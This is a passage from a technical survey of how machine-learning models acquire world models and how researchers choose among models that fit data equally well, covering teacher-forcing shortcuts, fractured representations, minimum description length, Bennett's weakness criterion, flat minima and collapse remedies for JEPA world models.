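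This made the predictions unstable. When the network used its own outputs as inputs for the next step, small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore introduced a second bias, stability, by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with tokens at every training set size they tried.

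The network was now accurate but still not Newtonian. When it received up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) but recovered the force less well (R² ≈ 0.9). It had apparently learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing along it.

The third bias, temporal locality, limited the network to the last two positions. For a short time step Δ, the next position is approximately

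r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + a(t)Δ²

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network already has both positions, so the acceleration is the only thing it still has to work out. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the fit for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

A network trained only to minimize prediction error can therefore learn to represent forces, so the loss alone does not explain the earlier failure. But this loss does not favor networks that do so. The network with the long history had the lower prediction error because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so a researcher who kept only the best predictor would have discarded the Newtonian network.

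Liu and colleagues knew in advance that Newton's law needs only two positions, but researchers would not know what inputs an undiscovered law needs. Their data were also simpler, since every star had the same mass. In the original simulation, the stars' masses varied by up to a factor of ten, and two positions do not reveal how strongly a star pulls. Their linear probe shows that the force can be read from the network's activations, but they did not use the inductive bias probe, which would test whether the network relies on the force in new tasks.

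Every orbit in the data was an ellipse, so representing the orbits as ellipses is not a mistake. The two networks should differ most when an orbit stops being an ellipse, for example when a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to do better in those cases, but they call this speculation.

### High scores by other routes

A network can also miss a simple solution because its training reveals too much of the answer. Language models learn to predict text through teacher forcing, which means they receive the true preceding tokens at every position, even where they would have predicted something else. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task on which teacher forcing fails.

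Suppose several separate paths lead out from a starting point. A network receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the start and the goal, and has to output the path between them. For example, the links might be 7→12, 12→31, 7→45 and 45→8, with 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. Working backward is easy, because only 45 leads to 8 and only 7 leads to 45. But during training the network is given "7, 45" before it has to predict 8, so it can just look up the link that begins with 45. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

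After the network has learned the cheat, it can learn to search backward only from predicting the first step out of the start, and a partly correct search does not reduce the loss. If the search takes five operations and the network could try ten different ones at each stage, there are 100,000 combinations, and perhaps only one of them reduces the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward it.

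Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 examples until the networks fit the examples perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same size and shape. On graphs with d paths, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as choosing a path at random. The result held for transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and for Mamba, which has a different design. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

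Training the networks to output the path in reverse largely solved the problem. In another experiment, the researchers hid the true path during training, so the networks had to predict all of it from the graph. The networks then failed to learn most graphs but succeeded on some of the easier ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently but describes the results as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

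In this case, unlike that of the lookup table, the losses differ. With five paths, a network that guesses the first step has an expected loss of at least ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, on each new graph, while one that plans can approach zero. Choosing the network with the lower loss would therefore correctly select the one that plans, but training does not find it.

The authors did not test very large models and do not know whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They suspect it could affect stories whose ending has to be planned before the beginning. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by tracing the path backward from the goal before it answers.

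An agent's other components can make up for a poor world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to predict latent representations, along with a policy and estimates of future reward. The agent learned from camera images to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. It earned high rewards even though its predictions further into the future bore almost no relation to what happened. When the researchers removed the other components and planned with the predictions alone, its reward fell sharply. The study measured performance by reward rather than prediction loss, but reward was an equally poor guide to the quality of the world model.

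### The same image from two networks

Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input can still differ internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found examples in Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the program varied the small networks that had generated them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so a single picture shows the network's output for every input.

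Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout as the bred network to reproduce one of these pictures, a skull. They started from random weights and used gradient descent, and the trained network reproduced the skull almost exactly. They plotted the activation of every neuron in both networks as an image. In the bred network, the two sides of the face were symmetrical from early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, only the last layer was symmetrical. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye, but in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

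The researchers call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of the face, separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

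A loss computed from the outputs could not favor one skull network over the other. The difference matters only when the network has to change, for example to draw a different face. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) expresses the same idea in causal terms: two representations can agree on all observations but disagree about the effects of interventions.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. The bred network inherited its symmetry from the skull's ancestors, which were simpler symmetrical shapes, whereas the trained network had a single fixed target from the start. In earlier experiments, networks that evolved toward a fixed picture, without people selecting images along the way, were also more bloated than the Picbreeder originals.

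Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the skull study, have since found a way to make gradient descent produce more regular networks. They train a second network to compress the activations of the first and add a term to the first network's loss that rewards activations that compress well. On a picture of a butterfly, adding this term left the output nearly the same but made the activations follow the butterfly's symmetry much better. In a very small network trained on division modulo 97, the fastest version of the method cut the median number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. The comparison runs already used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small and speeds up grokking.

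### From small networks to large language models

Kumar and colleagues argue that large language models have similar faults. In three attempts at each sum, GPT-3 always got 9 for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but always got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Apparently it did not use the same procedure for both. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

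Some studies describe what networks learn as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules in place of one general method. One study found rules in Othello-GPT that apply only to particular squares, such as one for a move to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. Others found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules that cover limited ranges of numbers. But many narrow rules can together form a correct model. Changing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves to match, and in their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games recovered most of the structure they tested for.

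The same researchers gave eight language models logic puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles, but its compression score was only 0.21, meaning it often judged new statements differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements. No model scored above 0.53. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to fill in missing force values for simulated planets, and most of the answers were poor. That test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

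There are good reasons to expect larger models to do better than the toy networks. A network trained on one narrow task can use any shortcut that works for it, but additional kinds of data rule out some of these shortcuts. Training on random walks produced a much better model of Manhattan than training on shortest routes, and the video generators that extrapolated a lamp's swing had first learned from broad collections of video. Language models also no longer depend on a single pass through the network. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote compact notes on the rules of unfamiliar games, could apply a written rule consistently even if its internal circuits were fractured.

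Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, perhaps through something like grokking. GPT-4 no longer makes GPT-3's mistake with the animals. But they point out that a network can also stop making visible mistakes because its separate procedures now cover more cases, just as the network trained on the skull image reproduces every pixel. They expect the remaining faults to appear where data are sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge, where AI could be most useful. Recent successes on unfamiliar games count against a strong version of this prediction.

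A weaker version is hard to test from a model's answers alone, because its supporters can attribute any correct answer to better coverage. But it implies that fractured models should need more examples to learn something new, and that correcting a fact or skill in one context should often leave it uncorrected in another. Researchers could test both predictions in large models with equal pretraining loss.

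## Choosing among models that fit: simplicity, weakness and readable structure

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that minimising error does not choose between models that fit the data equally well. The choice then depends on the optimiser. Researchers have proposed instead choosing the model with the shortest description, the model that rules out the least, or a model whose parts people can read.

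### Minimum description length

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned the preference for simple models into a calculation, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Imagine sending the data to someone who does not have the model. The message needs one part that describes the model and another that encodes the data with the model's help. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), which uses a close relative of MDL, writes the total length for a hypothesis h and examples E as

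C(h, E) = C(h) + C(E | h), where C(E | h) = −log₂ P(E | h)

C(h) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. C(E | h) is the total cross-entropy on the data, in bits, so the principle adds the length of the hypothesis to the usual loss.

Suppose a bus was late on 30 of the last 100 days. One model gives every day a 30% chance of lateness. Writing down its single probability takes 5 bits, and its loss is 0.88 bits per day, so the total is 5 + 88 = 93 bits. Another model has a separate probability for each day of the week. Its loss is only 0.80 bits per day, but its seven probabilities take 35 bits, so the total is 35 + 80 = 115 bits. MDL selects the first model because its total is smaller, even though the second has the lower loss.

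More data can reverse the choice. *Hodology* (2020) points out that a model's length stays fixed while the number of bits it saves on the data grows with every new set of observations. If the bus does run late more often on some weekdays, the longer model keeps saving 0.08 bits a day and makes up its extra 30 bits after 375 days. If the weekday differences were a coincidence, the daily saving shrinks toward zero as the record grows, and the longer model never makes up those 30 bits.

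None of this explains why shorter models should predict better. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) examines a partial answer from statistical learning theory. The theory can guarantee that a model's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data if the learner chooses from a class of models with limited capacity, meaning that the class can fit only a limited range of patterns. With a richer class, the learner has to give up some fit to the training data in favor of simplicity to keep such a guarantee. This reason for preferring simplicity does not assume that the world is simple.

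Capacity is a property of a class of models, and a class defined by a short formula can still have high capacity. The formula sin(ax) has only one adjustable number, a, but choosing the right a can split any number of suitably placed points into two groups in any way one likes.

### Dependence on the description language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. One could design a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the lookup table of falling stones, while squaring a number takes a page of code. In that language, the table would have a shorter description than d = 5t² and so would count as simpler.

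The usual reply is that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in two languages differ by at most a constant. If a program takes 1,000 bits in language A, language B can run it with an interpreter for A. Its length in B is then at most 1,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. Enough data will outweigh any fixed difference in length, which is why Solomonoff's error bound still holds when the language changes.

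The amount of data needed can be enormous, however. If the choice of language makes the better model's description 100,000 bits longer than its rival's, and the better model encodes each observation in 0.01 fewer bits, it takes 10 million observations to make up the difference. When two models predict all the available data equally well, the data can't offset the constant, and which model is selected depends only on the language. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, says that discussions often dismiss the constant without establishing whether it matters to the question at hand.

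The reply fails altogether for agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed languages in which the theoretical agent AIXI behaves absurdly. One language gives a very high weight to a world that is normal while the agent follows a fixed policy, such as never moving, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns this world a probability of 99%. Moving is then worth at most 0.01, so an agent that expects more than 0.01 from staying still will never move. Experience cannot correct the belief, because this world and the normal one produce identical observations until the agent moves.

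Another language makes every action look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Each program in it begins with m bits that determine when the world swaps the agent's two actions. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so on average neither action has an advantage.

As a result, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the language. AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different language from AIXI's own, and any policy that a computer can carry out can score close to the maximum under some language. These cases are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the second language unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. They also note that making the agent explore more would reduce the problem. But they say that the question of which language is natural has no answer in sight.

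*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* suggests that the difficulty comes from measuring program length, a syntactic property of a hypothesis that is easy to extract, when the important thing is what the hypothesis implies about the world.

### Weakness

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, has proposed judging a hypothesis by what it permits. He summarises the criterion in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

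The formal version starts with a vocabulary, a finite set of true-or-false tests that a system can apply to the world. A statement is a set of tests that can all be true together. The extension of a statement l consists of every statement that includes all the tests in l, possibly with more added:

Z(l) = { b : l ⊆ b }

The weakness of l is the size of its extension, |Z(l)|. The description length of l is the number of tests it contains. A task consists of some situations and the correct decisions in them. A hypothesis fits the task if, in those situations, it permits the correct decisions and no others.

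Bennett gives a small example in which the weakest and shortest hypotheses differ. It is easiest to read with the tests from Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, which describe strings of four bits. The first two bits are the input and the last two are the output. The learner has seen that 11 gives 11 and that 01 gives 01, and it has two hypotheses that fit:

- {j, k} combines two tests, "bit 3 equals bit 1" and "bit 4 equals bit 2". It permits four complete strings: 1111, 0101, 1010 and 0000.
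- {z} has a single test, which is true only of 1111 and 0101.

Description length selects {z}, and weakness selects {j, k}. If the next input is 10, {j, k} gives the output 10, and {z} permits no output.

Bennett's proof that the weakest hypothesis is optimal assumes that all tasks are equally probable. Suppose N possible decisions lie outside the situations the learner has seen, and the hypothesis permits n of them. A larger task may require any subset of the N decisions, which gives 2^N possibilities, and the hypothesis permits every required decision in 2^n of them. Its probability of generalizing is therefore

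2^n / 2^N

All hypotheses that fit the known task permit the same decisions within it, so the weakest one has the largest n. In the example, eight strings have a second bit of 0. The rule {j, k} permits two of them, so its probability is 4/256, compared with 1/256 for {z}.

This calculation counts a hypothesis as successful if it permits everything the larger task requires, even if it also permits wrong answers. Under Bennett's stricter definition of fitting a task, each hypothesis is right for exactly one of the 256 subsets, so a uniform distribution over tasks favors none of them. The looser count would also give a perfect score to the hypothesis "copy the input if bit 2 is 1, and otherwise allow any output", which predicts nothing about new inputs. Maximizing weakness favors the copying rule over this one only because the small vocabulary cannot express "allow any output".

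In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) reports having since repaired and restated the proof. The newer result concerns compatibility with future demands and does not penalise a model for permitting extra outputs. Bennett acknowledges that proving the weakest model gives exactly the right outputs would also require an assumption about which outputs are forbidden.

In Bennett's experiments, each task consisted of the 16 correct strings for adding or multiplying small binary numbers, with four bits of input and four of output. A program received some of these strings and had to learn to fill in one missing bit. It built two logical formulas that fit the strings it received, the weakest and the shortest. Bennett used the stricter standard, so a formula counted as generalizing only if it reproduced all 16 strings and nothing else. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number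 of example strings.

| Examples | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula generalized 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. The factor of 5 compares success rates of 5% and 1%, and the shortest formula's 1% represents only two or three trials. The difference with six examples of addition is within the margin of error, but the gap with 14 examples is large and much more reliable. These results are better evidence for choosing the weakest formula than the original proof, but they come from a world of 256 strings. A search for the weakest statement may have to consider up to 2^|v| candidates, where |v| is the size of the vocabulary, which is about a billion for a vocabulary of only 30 tests.

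The 2026 paper renames weakness "freedom" and applies it to neural networks. If a network produces n different outputs in some context, those outputs have 2^n − 1 nonempty subsets. The network's freedom is the product of these numbers over all contexts. For example, a network that produces three outputs in one context and one in another has a freedom of 7 × 1 = 7.

Bennett tested this as a selection criterion in 30 simulated worlds, each with 12 possible outputs. Some outputs were much more common than others in the training data, but all were equally common in the test. In each world, one method chose among 48 trained networks by their accuracy on held-out data like the training data. The other considered only networks within 3% of the best accuracy and ranked them by a score based mainly on freedom. On the test with equally common outputs, the probability that one of eight attempts was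 correct was 31.7% with the first method and 38.9% with the second, which did better in 29 of the 30 worlds. On data like the training data, the second method did slightly worse, at 76.5% compared with 78.7%.

Part of the advantage came from the choice of training settings. The method based on freedom could examine unlabelled inputs from the new test, and it usually picked networks trained with more compute. When both methods chose among networks with the same settings, the gain shrank to 0.6 percentage points, although it was positive in every world. Bennett also designed the test so that rare outputs became common, which favors a model that has kept them available.

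The measure is harder to apply to a language model, because the model gives every token a probability above zero. If every token with a nonzero probability counts as permitted, all language models have the same freedom. Researchers would have to set a threshold, and the result would depend on it. Freedom also ignores how often a model produces each output it permits. Suppose three outputs are equally likely to be correct and the model has two attempts. A model that splits its probability equally between two outputs succeeds half the time. A model that permits all three but gives one of them a probability of 99.8% succeeds 33% of the time.

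Weakness depends on a vocabulary just as length depends on a language. Bennett replies that the vocabulary is not arbitrary, because it represents a system's physical sensors, memory and circuits. This is a reasonable way to fix the vocabulary of a particular robot, but it gives no way to compare two networks that run on the same chip. Bennett accepts that comparisons require one fixed language.

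The assumption about tasks matters as much. Bennett acknowledges that another criterion can do better on a selected set of tasks, and the tasks people care about are a selected set. If most of them follow short rules, a preference for short rules may do better than weakness. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that no fixed ordering of hypotheses can predict generalization in every domain, and that a preference for simplicity works when it encodes facts about the domain. The same argument applies to a preference for weakness.

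Simplicity and weakness may also overlap more than their supporters suggest. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett grants that simplicity of form correlates with generalization. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) redefines weakness as the number of pairs of things that a hypothesis fails to distinguish, weighted by their importance, and links greater weakness to a shorter description. Choosing the weights still requires deciding which distinctions matter.

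### World models that people can read

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI alignment researcher, wants to choose the description language so that people can understand the result. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a process that would compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a symbolic language such as Python. The output would be a world model with no agent attached. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be hard but possible.

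The argument that such a model would have separable parts starts from how people understand complex systems. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts and treating each part as a unit. Ruthenis infers from this that the world is structured so that the details of its parts are largely independent of one another once the state of the whole is known.

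Compression should find this structure, because the shortest description states shared information only once. Suppose 1,000 animals of one species each take 500 bits to describe, and 400 of those bits are the same for all of them. Describing each animal separately takes 500,000 bits, while describing the species once and then each animal's differences takes 400 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,400 bits. Separating out shared information in this way at every level produces a hierarchy of concepts.

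Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the compressor would first define a better one in Python. Ruthenis expects this definition to be readable too. A neural network would make the definition long because every parameter would count toward its length, whereas a chain of small definitions, each building on the last, would be short. People could read the chain by starting with the Python terms they know and working forward.

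Earlier attempts to have computers learn symbolic models achieved little, mainly because searching through symbolic structures step by step is hard. Ruthenis proposes requiring only the output to be symbolic, so the search could use neural networks or any other method.

So far the agenda is a set of theoretical ideas, and Ruthenis has not built a system that carries them out. It divides the task into three problems:

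- Learning abstractions means finding, for example, what function leads from the molecules of a cell to the cell. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed and credits much of the progress to John Wentworth and David Lorell.
- "Truesight" means recognizing a familiar structure when it appears in different data, as when the same object falls on different cells of the eye. Ruthenis has a conceptual account but no formal one.
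- Assembling data sets means dividing raw data into comparable samples of the same structure, and work on it has barely begun.

Ruthenis estimated that the whole project would take three to five years, or under a decade on a more cautious view.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a short description will be readable. Programmers who compete to write the shortest program often produce code that nobody else can follow, and Ruthenis expects some of this. Human understanding also supports the inference less than the argument needs, since people recognize faces without being able to say how. Ruthenis replies that a model as understandable as people's own models would be enough. Because the compression has to be lossless, the description would also have to cover the movement of every leaf. Most of its bits would therefore describe details that few people need, a problem it shares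 with prediction loss.

An earlier essay by Ruthenis, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that capable AI systems will form unified, well-organized world models without special training. For example, an AI might play chess against someone while arguing with them. The person's moves reveal something about how they think, and the argument may distract them from the game, so the AI benefits from keeping all its knowledge in one place. Every other part of the system must also be able to read the world model, which favors a consistent format. If people could decode that format, they could discard the rest of the system and train a new policy on the world model alone.

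Ruthenis admits that the evidence from existing language models is mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Editing a fact about cheese did not change what the model said about particular cheeses. Ruthenis suspects that unified world models become useful only at a higher level of ability, or that researchers have not yet found them.

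Small, readable world models now exist. Language models have written programs for the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a neural network did the search and the result was symbolic, as Ruthenis recommends. However, those games are small, and the programs relied on concepts that the language models had already learned and that remain hidden in the models' parameters.

### Whether training already prefers simple models

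A separate criterion would be unnecessary if gradient descent already favored simple models. The main reason to think it might comes from the loss landscape, in which each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is its height. At a flat minimum, the parameters can change a lot before the loss rises. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flatness to description length. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains, the parameters at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take fewer bits to write down. For example, specifying a parameter between 0 and 2 to within 0.1 means choosing among 10 values, which takes about 3.3 bits, while specifying it to within 0.001 means choosing among 1,000 values, which takes about 10 bits.

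Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this more exact. In large networks, many changes to the parameters do not affect the output at all, so the minima form valleys of connected points. The theory measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε gets smaller. Leaving out slower-changing factors, this volume is proportional to

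ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. Take two parameters between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a circle with an area of about 0.0003, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they form a strip with an area of 0.04, and λ is 1/2. The strip is more than 100 times as large, so a random search would be far more likely to end there.

For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, the cost of a solution with average loss L on n examples is approximately

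nL + λ log n

Like the two-part code, this adds a penalty for complexity to the total loss on the data. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 nats per example higher than another's but a λ that is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, its poorer fit adds 10 nats and its lower λ subtracts about 460, so it has the lower total. With a million examples, the poorer fit adds 1,000 nats and the lower λ subtracts about 690, so the more complex solution has the lower total. The preference for simplicity is therefore strongest when data are scarce.

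The formula applies to Bayesian learning and may not hold for gradient descent. Carlsmith describes work in which Chris Mingard and colleagues treat gradient descent as an approximation of Bayesian sampling and find that randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions. Carlsmith is more convinced by the argument that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves the others free to reduce the loss elsewhere. Both arguments concern what is simple for a network, which may not be short when written in Python.

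Other research examines what leads gradient descent to flat regions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites 2017 evidence that training on small batches of examples finds flatter minima than training on large batches. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) says that larger steps have a similar effect because gradient descent cannot settle in a narrow valley when its steps are large. The paper adds that existing guarantees cover only a few special types of network.

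In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues identified a serious flaw in the simplest measures of flatness, which is that rescaling a network can make the same function look flat or sharp. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct product is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. But when w₁ is 10, a small change to w₂ has ten times the effect on the output, so the loss curves 100 times as sharply in that direction. The learning coefficient avoids this problem because smooth changes of coordinates do not alter the rate at which the volume shrinks.

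Recent experiments disagree about how much flatness matters. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) studied grokking, or delayed generalization, and found that flatness consistently predicted generalization. The researchers also pushed some networks away from flat solutions, and those networks generalized later. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. In language processing, however, *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) found that SAM, a popular method for seeking flat minima, often made models worse, even with twice the compute. SAM had mostly changed the scale of the models' outputs, not the shape of the function they computed.

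Bennett considers flatness a side effect of weakness. In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), he compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On images of handwritten digits, weakness correlated with generalization at 0.37 and sharpness at −0.23, while simplicity did not predict it. On images of clothing, the correlation for weakness was 0.38, and simplicity also had some predictive value. In both cases, weakness accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the networks' ranking.

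Ordinary training therefore seems to favor some kinds of simplicity, but too weakly or slowly to rely on. In the experiment on division modulo 97, the network memorized its training problems long before it found the general method, which fits in one line of Python. In a very small network, adding a penalty for activations that compress poorly shortened the delay.

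## Predicting abstract representations instead of raw observations

Simplicity and weakness are criteria for choosing among models that already predict the observations. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed changing what a model has to predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. LeCun's world model would turn both the present and the future into abstract representations and predict the future one from the present one, so it would not have to predict details such as the positions of the leaves.

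### The parts of a JEPA

LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for a latent representation). Let x be a few seconds of video and y the few seconds that follow. The system has these parts:

- Encoders turn x into a vector, Enc(x), and y into a vector, Enc(y).
- A predictor receives Enc(x) and outputs a guess at Enc(y). In a system that acts, it also receives the action a.
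- An optional latent variable, z, stands for whatever the present does not determine.

The loss is the distance between the guess and the encoding of what happened:

L = ‖ Pred(Enc(x), a, z) − Enc(y) ‖²

For a ball at the top of a ridge, z could have one value if the ball rolls left and another if it rolls right, and the predictor would give a definite prediction for each. Training has to limit the information in z. Otherwise z could carry all of Enc(y), and the predictor could copy Enc(y) from z without using the present.

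Training a JEPA adjusts the encoder along with the predictor, so it can also lower the loss by changing the target, which would be fixed if the loss were on pixels. This can remove unpredictable detail from the target. In the earlier example of a ball in front of a swaying tree, squared error on pixels was lower for the model that misplaced the ball. If the encoder records only the ball's position, the leaves add nothing to the loss, and the model that places the ball correctly has the lower loss.

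However, the loss rewards an encoder for keeping what is predictable, which may not be what is important. The brick pattern on the walls of Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game never changes, so the loss would not push a JEPA's encoder to drop it. Whether an approaching car will run a stop sign is hard to predict, so leaving it out lowers the loss. LeCun proposes representing such events through z, but the main JEPA world models built since then output a single prediction without it. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible encodings. If the encoder outputs −1 for a ball that has rolled left and +1 for one that has rolled right, the best prediction is 0, with an expected error of 1. The encoder can remove this error by not recording which side the ball is on, but a robot relying on that encoder could not tell where the ball was even after it had rolled.

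LeCun also proposed stacking JEPAs, so that higher levels leave out more detail and predict further ahead. A high level might predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, while a low level predicts the movements of the cook's hands over a fraction of a second. A planner would choose the high-level steps and then treat them as subgoals for the level below.

### Collapse

If the prediction target can change during training, a model can minimize the loss without learning anything. Suppose the encoder outputs 7 for every observation and the predictor outputs 7 for every input. The loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, on any data, so testing on held-out data does not expose the failure. Used alone, this loss would select such a model over any model that makes even small errors.

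Researchers call this collapse, and it can also be partial. If an encoder halves every number it outputs and the predictor does the same, the squared error falls to a quarter, although the model contains no more information than before. Because each encoder sets its own scale, the prediction losses of two JEPAs can't be compared directly. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes dimensional collapse, in which the encodings still vary but only within a small part of the available space. For example, an encoding of 64 numbers might contain only four independent ones.

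### Remedies and their assumptions

One early remedy for collapse was to show the system many mismatched pairs of x and y and train it to keep their encodings apart. LeCun considered this impractical for encodings with many dimensions. Another remedy is to use an encoder already trained on other data and keep it fixed. DINO-WM, for instance, predicts the encodings of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on about 142 million images. The encodings cannot collapse because the encoder is fixed, but the world model can then represent only the information that the encoder preserves.

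Many JEPAs instead keep two copies of the encoder. Gradient descent trains the main copy, while the second copy encodes the future to produce the prediction target. The second copy receives no gradient, so gradient descent can't lower the loss by moving the target directly toward the prediction. After each training step, the second copy's parameters move slightly toward the main copy's, for instance to a weighted average of 99.9% their old values and 0.1% the main copy's values.

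A constant encoding would still have zero loss, so the method relies on gradient descent not drifting there. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that such training does not in general minimize any well-defined objective. The training loss of recent JEPAs is also a poor selection criterion because, according to Balestriero and LeCun, it correlates poorly with how useful the encodings are and may even rise during training.

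A third approach adds penalties to the loss. In a method called VICReg, each number in the encoding has to vary across a batch of observations. If its standard deviation is σ, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − σ)

which equals 1 for a constant and 0 once σ reaches 1. A second penalty discourages the numbers from repeating one another, by keeping the covariance between them low.

Penalties on variance and covariance can miss a bad encoding. Balestriero and LeCun give an example in which each encoding is a pair of numbers, and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability. Both numbers can have a variance of 1, and their covariance is zero, so there is no penalty, even though the encodings all lie on two lines that form an X. The weights on these penalties also need tuning. PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, has seven loss terms with six adjustable weights, and Maes and colleagues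 tried 256 combinations of weights to find good ones.

### LeJEPA's regularizer

Balestriero and LeCun's own remedy, from November 2025, requires the encodings to form a standard Gaussian cloud, which is centered on zero and has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Their regularizer, SIGReg, checks this one direction at a time:

1. Encode a batch of N observations.
2. Choose a random direction and project each encoding onto it, which gives N numbers h₁, …, h_N.
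3. Measure how far these numbers are from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Average the result over many directions, and draw new directions for the next batch.

The measure in step 3 is

T = ∫ w(t) | (1/N) Σ e^(i t hₙ) − e^(−t²/2) |² dt

The first term inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, which determines their distribution. The second is that of the bell curve, and the weight w(t) keeps the integral finite. If every encoding collapses to zero, the first term is 1 for every t and the penalty is large. The X also fails the test because half its points project to exactly zero in the direction of one of its lines, which does not happen with a bell curve.

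A theorem guarantees that a cloud is Gaussian if its projection in every direction is Gaussian. The full loss is the prediction loss plus SIGReg, balanced by a single weight λ, and it needs no second encoder. LeJEPA learns from still photographs, where x and y are different crops of the same picture. A simple classifier using its encodings correctly identified 79% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

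The new loss is also a better selection criterion. Its rank correlation with classification accuracy was about 85% across many training runs, and nearly 99% when Balestriero and LeCun divided the loss by λ^0.4. They chose the exponent by comparing several on these same results, so the second figure is probably optimistic. Even with a correlation of 85%, researchers could choose between trained models without labeled data, at least when the eventual task is to classify similar images.

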